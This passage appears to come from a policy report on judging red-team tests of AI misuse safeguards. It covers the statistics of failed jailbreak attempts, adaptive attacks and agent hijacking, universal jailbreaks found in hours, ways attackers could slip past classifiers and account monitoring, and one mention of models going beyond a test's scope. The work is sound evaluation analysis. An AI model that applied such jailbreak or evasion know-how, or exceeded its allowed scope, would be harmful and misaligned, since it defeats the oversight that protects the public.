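All these figures assume the attempts are independent, but testers often send families of similar requests, which tend to fail or succeed together. A standard correction, which Kaur describes as approximate, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 300 attempts came in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as about 88 independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to 3.4%.

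Skilled testers violate the assumption even more, because they base each attempt on what they learned from the previous one. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, however many requests it contains. Another trial would need a different person, or a fresh start with nothing carried over. Counted this way, three failed campaigns are consistent with a chance of up to 63% that the next one will succeed (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). For the private contest on Fable 5, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.15% from 2,000 failed submissions. But contestants presumably learned from their failures and submitted variations, so the proper limit is higher, and nobody can work out how much higher without knowing how many people took part.

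Graders can also mistake a success for a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders recognise only half of the answers that would help an attacker, 300 apparent failures are still consistent with a success rate of 2%.

### When the attacker tries again

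The formula from the earlier example of 50 tries also shows what a 99% block rate means for an attacker who can retry. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries below 5%, the safeguard would have to let through no more than about one try in 2,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 6,000 attempts without a success to support that claim, or about 60 for every try the attacker gets.

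In practice, repeating a request often helps less than this. CAISI tried five kinds of agent hijacking on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NIST's *Technical Blog*, first published in January 2025. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% after 25 tries. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 tries would have been practically certain. The tasks evidently differed a lot in difficulty, and repetition helped little with the hardest ones.

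An average success rate can hide this kind of difference. A rate of 1% could mean that every harmful request gets through one time in a hundred, in which case about 63% of the requests will succeed within 100 tries. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, in which case only 1% of the requests will succeed, even after 100 tries each.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed the effect on Llama 2, an old Meta model, by varying the settings that control how random its answers are. Except at the most random settings, around 20% of harmful requests succeeded on one try. But the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. A developer that reports only the single-try figure would miss this increase.

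Determined attackers also learn from their failures and concentrate on the requests and techniques that come closest to working, so their later tries are usually better than their first. The formula can therefore understate the danger they pose, and it can overstate the danger from someone who only repeats requests.

### How many weaknesses did both teams miss?

Two teams that test the same product can use the overlap between their findings to estimate what they missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. Together they know of 18. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses in the product, the total is

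12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30,

and 12 are still unknown. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. It would be 40 if the teams had shared 3 findings instead of 4, and 24 if they had shared 5. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same weakness, since two jailbreaks that look different may exploit the same flaw.

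A more serious problem is that the teams may not search independently. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) says this is where the method fails in software inspection, and notes that the count always depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Anthropic told both CAISI and UK AISI about known weaknesses in its classifiers in 2025. Hints like these lead both teams to the same places, so their findings overlap more and the estimated total is too low. If the teams instead divide the product between them, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high.

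The method also fails when some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. A product might have 100 weaknesses, 4 of them so obvious that every team finds them. Suppose the first team also finds 8 of the 96 hard ones and the second finds 6. More likely than not, the teams will have no hard ones in common. If so, the counts are again 12, 10 and 4, which gives an estimate of 30 although the true total is 100.

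More teams would make the estimate more reliable. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Two government institutes could still use the calculation as a warning. If both searched the same parts of a product and found plenty of weaknesses but hardly any in common, many more probably remain. A large overlap would be much weaker evidence that few remain, because shared hints or a few easy weaknesses could also explain it. Outsiders cannot attempt the estimate for Anthropic's classifiers because the company did not say which institute found which weaknesses.

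### Old techniques and new ones

Repeating the technique in Amazon's report more times would make Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repair of Fable 5 more precise, but testers would learn nothing about a technique that nobody has reported yet.

Averaging over many known techniques does not solve the problem. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks by one technique, 99% by another and 40% by a third has an average block rate of 79%. But an attacker who knows to use the third technique is blocked only 40% of the time.

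CAISI's experiments on agent hijacking show how large the difference can be. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, that the teams had not designed them for. Before these tests, a developer could truthfully have reported that its model resisted 89% of attempts with the strongest existing attack.

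Researchers have repeatedly found that defences are much weaker against adaptive attacks, which people tailor to a particular defence, than against fixed lists of old attacks.

A failed attack is even weaker evidence of a safeguard's strength if it was developed against an easier target. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not vice versa. If jailbreaks behave similarly, the failure of 30 publicly known jailbreaks against Fable 5 is weak evidence of its strength, because many were presumably developed on less robust models.

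### From the test list to the wider world

A fixed list of harmful requests has a related problem, which NIST has examined for AI tests in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the test questions are only a sample. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

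Keller and colleagues worked with tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the distinction is just as useful for safeguards. Suppose testers send each of 30 harmful requests 100 times, and the safeguard blocks all 3,000 attempts. For those 30 requests, the average success rate of an attack is below about 0.1%. But the testers have tried only 30 of the many similar requests an attacker might send, so by the rule of three, almost 10% of such requests could still get through. To lower that limit, the testers would need new requests, because repeating the same 30 would not help.

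Keller and colleagues recommend considering a type of statistical model that treats the difficulty of each question as a draw from a wider range. It gives narrower estimates of generalized accuracy but requires extra assumptions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one of NIST's examples, a group of AI models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments, but they were more consistent when answering the same table question repeatedly. In a safeguard test, an attacker who can retry would gain more from inconsistency, because a request that fails once may succeed later.

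Even generalized accuracy describes performance only on questions similar to those in the test. A larger sample of openly malicious requests would have given CAISI a better estimate of how GLM-5.2 handles them, but it would not have revealed that the model would accept every exploit task without the malicious framing.

It is hard to know which requests belong in the wider group. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found, unsurprisingly, that they differed measurably from ordinary use. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Developers have some in their logs and could let government testers draw from these.

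A poorly chosen list of test requests can make a safeguard look too weak as well as too strong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that a published test treated as forbidden. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a model had answered all ten, the test would have recorded a 100% success rate for attackers, even though only one answer would clearly have violated the policy.

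### The strongest claim a failed attack supports

A failed attack by itself shows only that this team, with this access and this budget, did not find this kind of jailbreak in this version. For example, Trajectory Labs did not find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours. That does not prove that Fable 5.1 has none, or that an attacker would need more than 74 hours to find one, because another team might start with a better idea. If the developer later changes the product, the result still applies only to the old version.

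Even the amount of effort testers put in may be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifier system, had to estimate how long its red-teamers had worked. The researchers divided the programme into short periods, counted those in which a participant was active, and adjusted the length of the periods until the total matched what participants had reported in a survey. They acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours.

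Going beyond the narrow claim requires estimating how likely the team was to find a jailbreak if one existed. Kaur recommends a positive control, a test on a model known to have the weakness. For safeguards, the developer could give teams an older product with a universal jailbreak that only the developer knows about, and record how often they find it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report this rate. Anthropic's automated attacker had something close to a positive control in Opus 4.8. It did well enough against that model that incompetence alone cannot explain its failures against Fable 5.

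An estimate should also take account of how earlier safeguards have fared. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet occurred, argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to use all the available information. Suppose officials think, from past experience, that there is an 80% chance that a new product has a universal jailbreak. Trials on older products suggest that their team would find it half the time. If the team fails, the chance that there is one falls only to

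(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%.

If the team would have found it nine times out of ten, the same failure lowers the chance to 29%. An announcement that "testers found no universal jailbreak" would read the same in both cases.

### Raising the attacker's costs

A breakable safeguard can still prevent harm if getting past it takes longer than most attackers will tolerate. In the hijacking contest described above, attackers hijacked all 13 models at least once, but they succeeded far more often against some models than others, which matters to a customer choosing between them.

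*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), co-written by UK AISI staff, turns this idea into a way of estimating the risk from novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered while the developer records how long it takes. When the developer would have closed an account, it adds the time an attacker would need to get a new one. The developer then combines these times with experts' estimates of how long the harmful project takes and how long people would persist with it.

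In an invented example, a project takes a novice 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unprotected model. Of 100 people who might try it, 30 would persist for 10 weeks, 20 for 15 weeks, 5 for 30 weeks and 2 for 40 weeks. The unprotected model therefore adds 28 attempts to the 2 that would have happened anyway. A safeguard that takes 5 weeks to get past prevents 10 of the 28, and one that takes 20 weeks prevents 25. One that takes more than 30 weeks prevents all 28, because the project would be faster without the model. All of these safeguards can be broken, but a red team that fails for long enough provides evidence about which one the developer has.

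Testers' failure to break a safeguard is stronger evidence when they had privileged access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving red teams full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the thresholds at which the safeguards react. If experts with such advantages fail, less skilled people without them will probably need more time than the experts spent. But a looser threshold helps testers only with attacks that have to get past it. The weakness that let government testers avoid Anthropic's classifiers entirely in 2025 would presumably have been exploitable at any threshold. The paper acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to relate the difficulty of an attack to the overall risk.

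Clymer and colleagues set out the conditions under which the argument from cost holds. The red-teamers must, on average, be more competent than the attackers, have resources to match theirs and want to succeed. Their requests must represent what attackers would ask for, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the product's. A team of well-paid specialists with design documents and live classifier scores could easily meet the first three conditions if the attackers are novices working alone.

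The conditions are harder to maintain after a release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses. Ten testers working 100 hours each spend a total of 1,000 hours, while 20,000 curious users trying for one hour each spend 20,000. Once a user posts a working technique online, the argument depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the weakness. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

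Testers' failure to break a safeguard is weakest as evidence that a foreign intelligence service would also fail, because the service can hire equally skilled people, keep a jailbreak secret and continue for months. One of the service's employees could match Trajectory Labs' 74 hours in about two weeks.

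## Is the tested system the one the public uses?

The results of a safeguard test apply to a product only if customers get the version that testers attacked. In April 2026, UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's new model GPT-5.5 and then could not establish whether the repaired version was any better.

### GPT-5.5's unverified repair

UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked because of a "configuration issue" in the version OpenAI provided.

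GPT-5.5 has a fast classifier that picks out passages related to cybersecurity, and a second AI model that reads them and blocks the high-risk ones. A wrong setting in either could make the product look much weaker or stronger than it is. OpenAI does not explain what went wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the fault was in the deployed version, which would mean the public's version had it too, but OpenAI refers only to the version it gave UK AISI.

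OpenAI also had other outside experts attack the cyber safeguards. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks these experts found. This claim does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak, jailbreaks that OpenAI considered less severe, or unverified jailbreaks.

When GPT-5.5 went on sale, the public did not know whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked, or how long the team would have needed to find another. OpenAI may have tried the jailbreak again, but it has not reported doing so. UK AISI could have tried it on the public product after the launch, probably within a day. The posts on UK AISI's website up to late October 2026 include an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, but no later retest of its safeguards.

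The next published evidence is about a different model, GPT-5.6. UK AISI attacked it in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some of them let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. UK AISI had far more inside information than a real attacker would, but OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

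OpenAI says it mitigated everything four private testing organisations found in GPT-5.6 before launch. But it says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI found, and UK AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI does not report that UK AISI checked the final fixes, so GPT-5.6 launched with much the same gap in the evidence as GPT-5.5.

Developers could narrow this gap by giving every configuration an identifier that covers the model's weights, classifiers, thresholds and written policy. If testers recorded the identifier and the developer published the one for the launch product, anyone could see whether they matched, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. Testers could also start with a few requests whose correct outcome they know, which would often reveal a misconfigured classifier before they spent days testing it. Such mistakes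 are ordinary. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI corrected some health results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

The developer assigns the identifiers, and outsiders usually cannot check that its servers are running what an identifier describes. A plain disclosure of what was tested is still useful. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5's biological capabilities, worked on two early versions that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat the tests on the released model.

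### What CAISI tested

CAISI also worked on GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI's account of that work covers only the model's capabilities. CAISI received a version representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals. Working with other parts of the government, it examined whether these versions could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in capability over a version of the older GPT-5 that did not refuse. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on cybersecurity puzzles and on a test of finding security flaws, but CAISI's specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, when they questioned GPT-5.5 themselves.

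When the launch version refused one of their cyber requests, the specialists switched to the version with reduced refusals. In a safeguard evaluation, they would have tried to get past the refusal. CAISI may have attacked the safeguards in work that OpenAI does not mention, but a customer who reads that CAISI tested GPT-5.5 cannot infer that CAISI tried to jailbreak it.

A capability evaluation can also make the public product look worse than it is. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a cyber evaluation that included GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The agency gave the models live internet access and switched off Sol's cyber classifiers. OpenAI reports that UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving Sol. The public version of Sol has those classifiers, which might have blocked some of what the model did, but this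 test cannot show whether they would have.

### Safeguards that a short test misses

Some of OpenAI's safeguards act on accounts rather than on single requests. If an account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes staff review it. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or close it. GPT-6 Astra can also refuse more requests when OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A red team that starts with a new account, or that OpenAI has exempted from bans, may never encounter these safeguards, and would then find the product weaker than a real attacker would.

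How much account review adds depends on what the monitoring catches. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring on deliberately difficult examples, and it flagged 80.6% of the high-risk cyber ones. If real requests resemble those examples and each miss is independent, someone who sent three high-risk requests would escape notice less than 1% of the time (0.194³ ≈ 0.7%). But a universal jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor will probably hide the others too, and then repeated requests raise the chance of detection much less.

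A short test also cannot show whether reviewers would spot an attacker among a very large number of ordinary users, because the developer usually knows which accounts belong to the testers. To find out, a government body would have to run accounts covertly for weeks, mixing harmful requests with ordinary work. One or two senior people at the company could know about the exercise, so that nobody mistook it for a real attack.

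Testing a developer's identity checks would probably require investigators with experience of fraud, since red-teamers who are good at getting round classifiers may know little about forging a company's credentials. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI lets verified security professionals do work that it blocks for everyone else. An attacker might apply under a false identity or steal a member's account. OpenAI seems to take account theft seriously, since it requires individual members to turn on extra account security to keep their access to its most cyber-capable models.

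Testers also cannot measure how fast a developer responds to a new jailbreak unless somebody reports one. OpenAI has a rapid response team for GPT-5.6. A government body could measure the team's response time by reporting a jailbreak through the public channel, without identifying itself, and checking every few hours whether it still worked. Many more people could complete a long project with a jailbreak that lasted a month than with one that failed within a day.

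CAISI's agreements with developers provide for assessments after release, so it could do much of this without new powers if the companies consented. Live tests are a good way to check that earlier results still hold, but they are a poor replacement for tests before release because attackers can already exploit any weakness the testers find. OpenAI does a version of this for biology through a bounty programme, in which researchers it has selected look for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after its release.

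### One model name, several products

OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds and practices vary by "product surface", meaning where people use the model. A jailbreak that gets someone banned from ChatGPT may have milder consequences elsewhere. One day after publishing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI updated it with information about safeguards in its API, the interface businesses use to build the model into their own products.

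A business that uses the API may have thousands of customers behind a single account. It can attach an identifier to each customer's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Without identifiers, OpenAI may have to tolerate an attacker or penalize a harmless business.

When a model is offered through a cloud platform, the cloud provider may know who the customer is, while the developer knows which patterns of use are dangerous, and perhaps neither can connect the two. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI study also known as NIST AI 800-4, cites earlier research that found developers, hosts and providers have "only partial information" for monitoring. The safeguards on a cloud platform may work as well as those on the developer's own service, but testers who attack only the developer's service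 cannot establish that.

Two different models can share a name. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while Codex, its coding tool, kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. A tester who jailbroke "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT later that month had attacked a different model from the one in Codex, a more natural place to write an exploit.

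A model's settings can also affect its test results. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer. But on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it. The difference is small and concerns capability, but a safeguard result could shift in the same way. A test report should therefore identify the product and the setting as well as the model.

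### Why results for hosted services do not carry over to open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 can run it without classifiers or account bans. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) until it stops refusing. So if UK AISI spent months failing to jailbreak a hosted model, that would mean very little for a downloadable copy of the same model.

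A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be part of the weights and survive this treatment. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The best test is to give testers the weights, some computing power and relevant data, and measure the resources they need to restore the missing ability. This is much more informative than measuring how many hours they need to get the model to answer through prompting.

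Test results also go out of date differently for hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model can become safer after a test because its developer has fixed it, or less safe because someone has found a new attack. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded only become easier to misuse, because fine-tuning gets cheaper and more widely known.

### How a result goes out of date

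OpenAI changed one of its main ChatGPT models, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026 and again in June. On OpenAI's test of difficult requests for gore, the share of acceptable answers was 60% for the original version, 80% after the May update and 83% after the June one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users in August, scored 77%. These scores measure the models without their outer safeguards and don't cover weapons. But they show how much a product's behaviour can change within a few months, while people still cite an old test of it.

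Developers also change their classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model as it writes. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because those patterns differ, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about the next. In its first report on trends in frontier AI, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, from ten minutes to almost seven hours, for some kinds of malicious request. A change can also weaken protection, for instance when a developer loosens a classifier because it blocks too many harmless requests.

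Attack methods improve even when the product stays the same. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers using it might have broken a product that had withstood their attacks in January.

The obvious remedy is to retest after every material change, but somebody has to decide which changes are material. Material changes would include new weights, a retrained classifier, a looser policy, sale through a new platform and a major new attack technique. A team the size of CAISI's cannot spend weeks attacking every monthly update. It could keep a private library of past jailbreaks, replay them automatically after each change, and send in experts only when an old attack works again or the change is large.

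OpenAI does the automatic part itself. It checked that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which can reveal whether a later update has undone a fix. It also ran new automated attacks. To test whether Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts in one jailbreak test from an attacking model that was not used in that training.

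Developers should not decide alone when a retest is due, because they have a commercial reason to call a change minor. Anthropic's promise after the Fable 5 restriction covers new safeguards it builds in response to a significant jailbreak. As worded, the promise does not require a retest when the company relaxes a safeguard, which is when customers might need one most.

### Monitoring after release

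CAISI has published few safeguard tests, but it has also studied what happens after AI systems are released. For NIST AI 800-4, its staff reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report concludes that tests before release are valuable but mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It divides monitoring into six categories, including security monitoring, which covers attacks and misuse.

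The study surveys problems and does not require developers to do anything. Participants complained that there were no standards to monitor against, and one did not know whether to report a model's behaviour and an ordinary security flaw to the same place. Others said incident tracking relied too much on news coverage. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and developers' privacy commitments to business customers may prevent them from sharing the rest. Four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time the study came out in March 2026, which may have made it harder for CAISI to build on the work.

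Instead of sharing users' conversations, developers could give CAISI figures on how many accounts they closed for attempted cyber misuse, how many jailbreaks people reported, and how long each repair took. This would avoid much of the privacy problem and cover bans and response times, which a test before release can hardly measure. The figures would still omit the most successful attacks, because a jailbreak that evades the classifiers may leave no sign in the logs. A fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers had given up or that they had become better at avoiding detection, so officials would need live tests to interpret the numbers.

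In the same month, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data that its owners do not want to share. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes joint research on evaluating AI when the models, data or test questions must stay confidential. It gives effects on workers and productivity as examples of what the research might help measure. It does not mention access to live services or give CAISI a right to inspect a developer's production systems.

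OpenMined's software could still help with part of the problem. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that keep their contents hidden even from its operator. Google could not see the test questions or answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights, as OpenMined describes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A government could use such a set-up to keep its test requests out of the developer's training data. Enclaves can also usually produce a signed record of the software they ran, which would make a version identifier much harder to fake.

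But the Gemini tests were not attacks on a live service with all its safeguards running. A developer could put its classifiers in the enclave with the model, but it could not easily include its account reviewers or response team, because they need to see suspicious requests to act on them and the enclave would hide those requests.

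## Who controls what testers see and what the public learns?

Suppose a CAISI specialist finds a universal jailbreak in an American model three weeks before its launch. The developer and government officials both influence whether the public hears about it, partly through decisions they made before the test began. The developer chose to show CAISI the model and decided which version and what access to provide. Officials chose to test safeguards rather than capabilities, and they may classify the result. The developer then decides whether to delay the launch and writes the system card, which is often the only public account of the test. CAISI could publish its own account if the White House allowed it.

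The developer has the earliest control over what testers see. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes an "undisclosed-models loophole" that lets a company keep an unreleased model from the government. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026 and faced no export controls. It wants developers to disclose any system that matches or beats their best existing one on the government's classified cyber tests, whatever its stage of development. This would let officials see more models but would not give the public any more information.

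### CAISI stops publishing

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. When CAISI announced the agreements, a spokesperson said the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government has not published the memoranda, so outsiders do not know whether CAISI is allowed to publish a finding over a developer's objection.

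On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The Journal's unnamed sources said the decision came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to Trump's AI agenda but gave no reason for the pause.

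Concern about misuse is a weak reason to stop the kind of report CAISI had been publishing. An attacker gains little from reading that DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests, since anyone can download the model and test it. Rivalry between agencies may have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

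Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argues in his letter that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also notes that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's cyber assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore join the classified tests without learning everything officials concluded about its own model.

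CAISI published reports again that summer on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It seems to have published nothing comparable on an American model since the pause. The reason may be innocent, since CAISI can download an open-weight model and owes its developer no confidentiality. The administration may also have allowed only the reports that suited its trade policy. Either way, people who rely on CAISI's publications learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models and hardly anything about those of American ones.

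In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If the pause was meant to last only until officials had implemented the order, they could have ended it in August, when they finished the voluntary framework. NIST did publish its draft on uplift studies in late November, but the draft explains how to run a test and does not assess anyone's safeguards. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House also recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which gives it a more direct route into CAISI's work.

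### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The tests cover models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not released the text when CBS News reported on the subject again on 10 September.

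Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions and the threshold for a "covered" model. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. This is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure, such as how a developer applies, which agencies see its model, and whether anyone attacks the model's safeguards. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether it applies to open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

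Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported allegations that officials could use the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. Officials could refute such allegations more easily if they published the framework.

The government quickly released 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished by the speed but judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September. But by early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had refused in writing to give Protect Democracy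 key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The act allows agencies to withhold properly classified material, so a court might accept some of the refusal.

### American testers first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

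This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could find them in US government networks too, and officials would want to repair those first. But lending a model to government testers in an allied country exposes American systems far less than selling it to the public does. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can buy access like any other customer, but without the unprotected versions and live classifier scores that make its tests efficient.

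The official also told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their launches earlier in the year. Either US agencies had already tested those models when UK AISI received them, or officials had applied the policy less strictly.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have gone along with the request so far. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, and said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and its response to the request is less clear.

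The White House backed down within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give UK AISI models before release. UK AISI then helped test Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, though its known work concerned the models' own behaviour rather than their safeguards. The public learned of both the request and the reversal through unnamed officials and newspaper reports, so the policy could change again just as quietly.

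Cairncross and his office were involved in halting CAISI's reports, making the request about UK AISI and refusing to release the framework documents. A single White House office has therefore influenced what CAISI publishes, what a foreign evaluator sees and what the public can learn about the rules.

### When the second evaluator comes late

A second evaluator helps most before a launch. Suppose CAISI has a 40% chance of finding a particular jailbreak and UK AISI has a 70% chance, and that they search independently. The chance that both miss it is

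0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

If UK AISI gets no access, the jailbreak has a 60% chance of surviving to launch. If UK AISI gets access only after the launch, it may well find the jailbreak, but attackers will have had just as long to look for it. Real teams share ideas and hints, so adding a second team usually helps less than it does in this example.

The public loses information as well. Readers know that UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and made quick progress against Fable 5 because the developers published its findings. If CAISI does not publish and UK AISI has no access, a system card can describe only the developer's own tests and those of the private firms it chose. UK AISI also loses the chance to compare the hours its team needed for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because a test months later, with newer attack methods, would not give a fair comparison.

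### Money and staff

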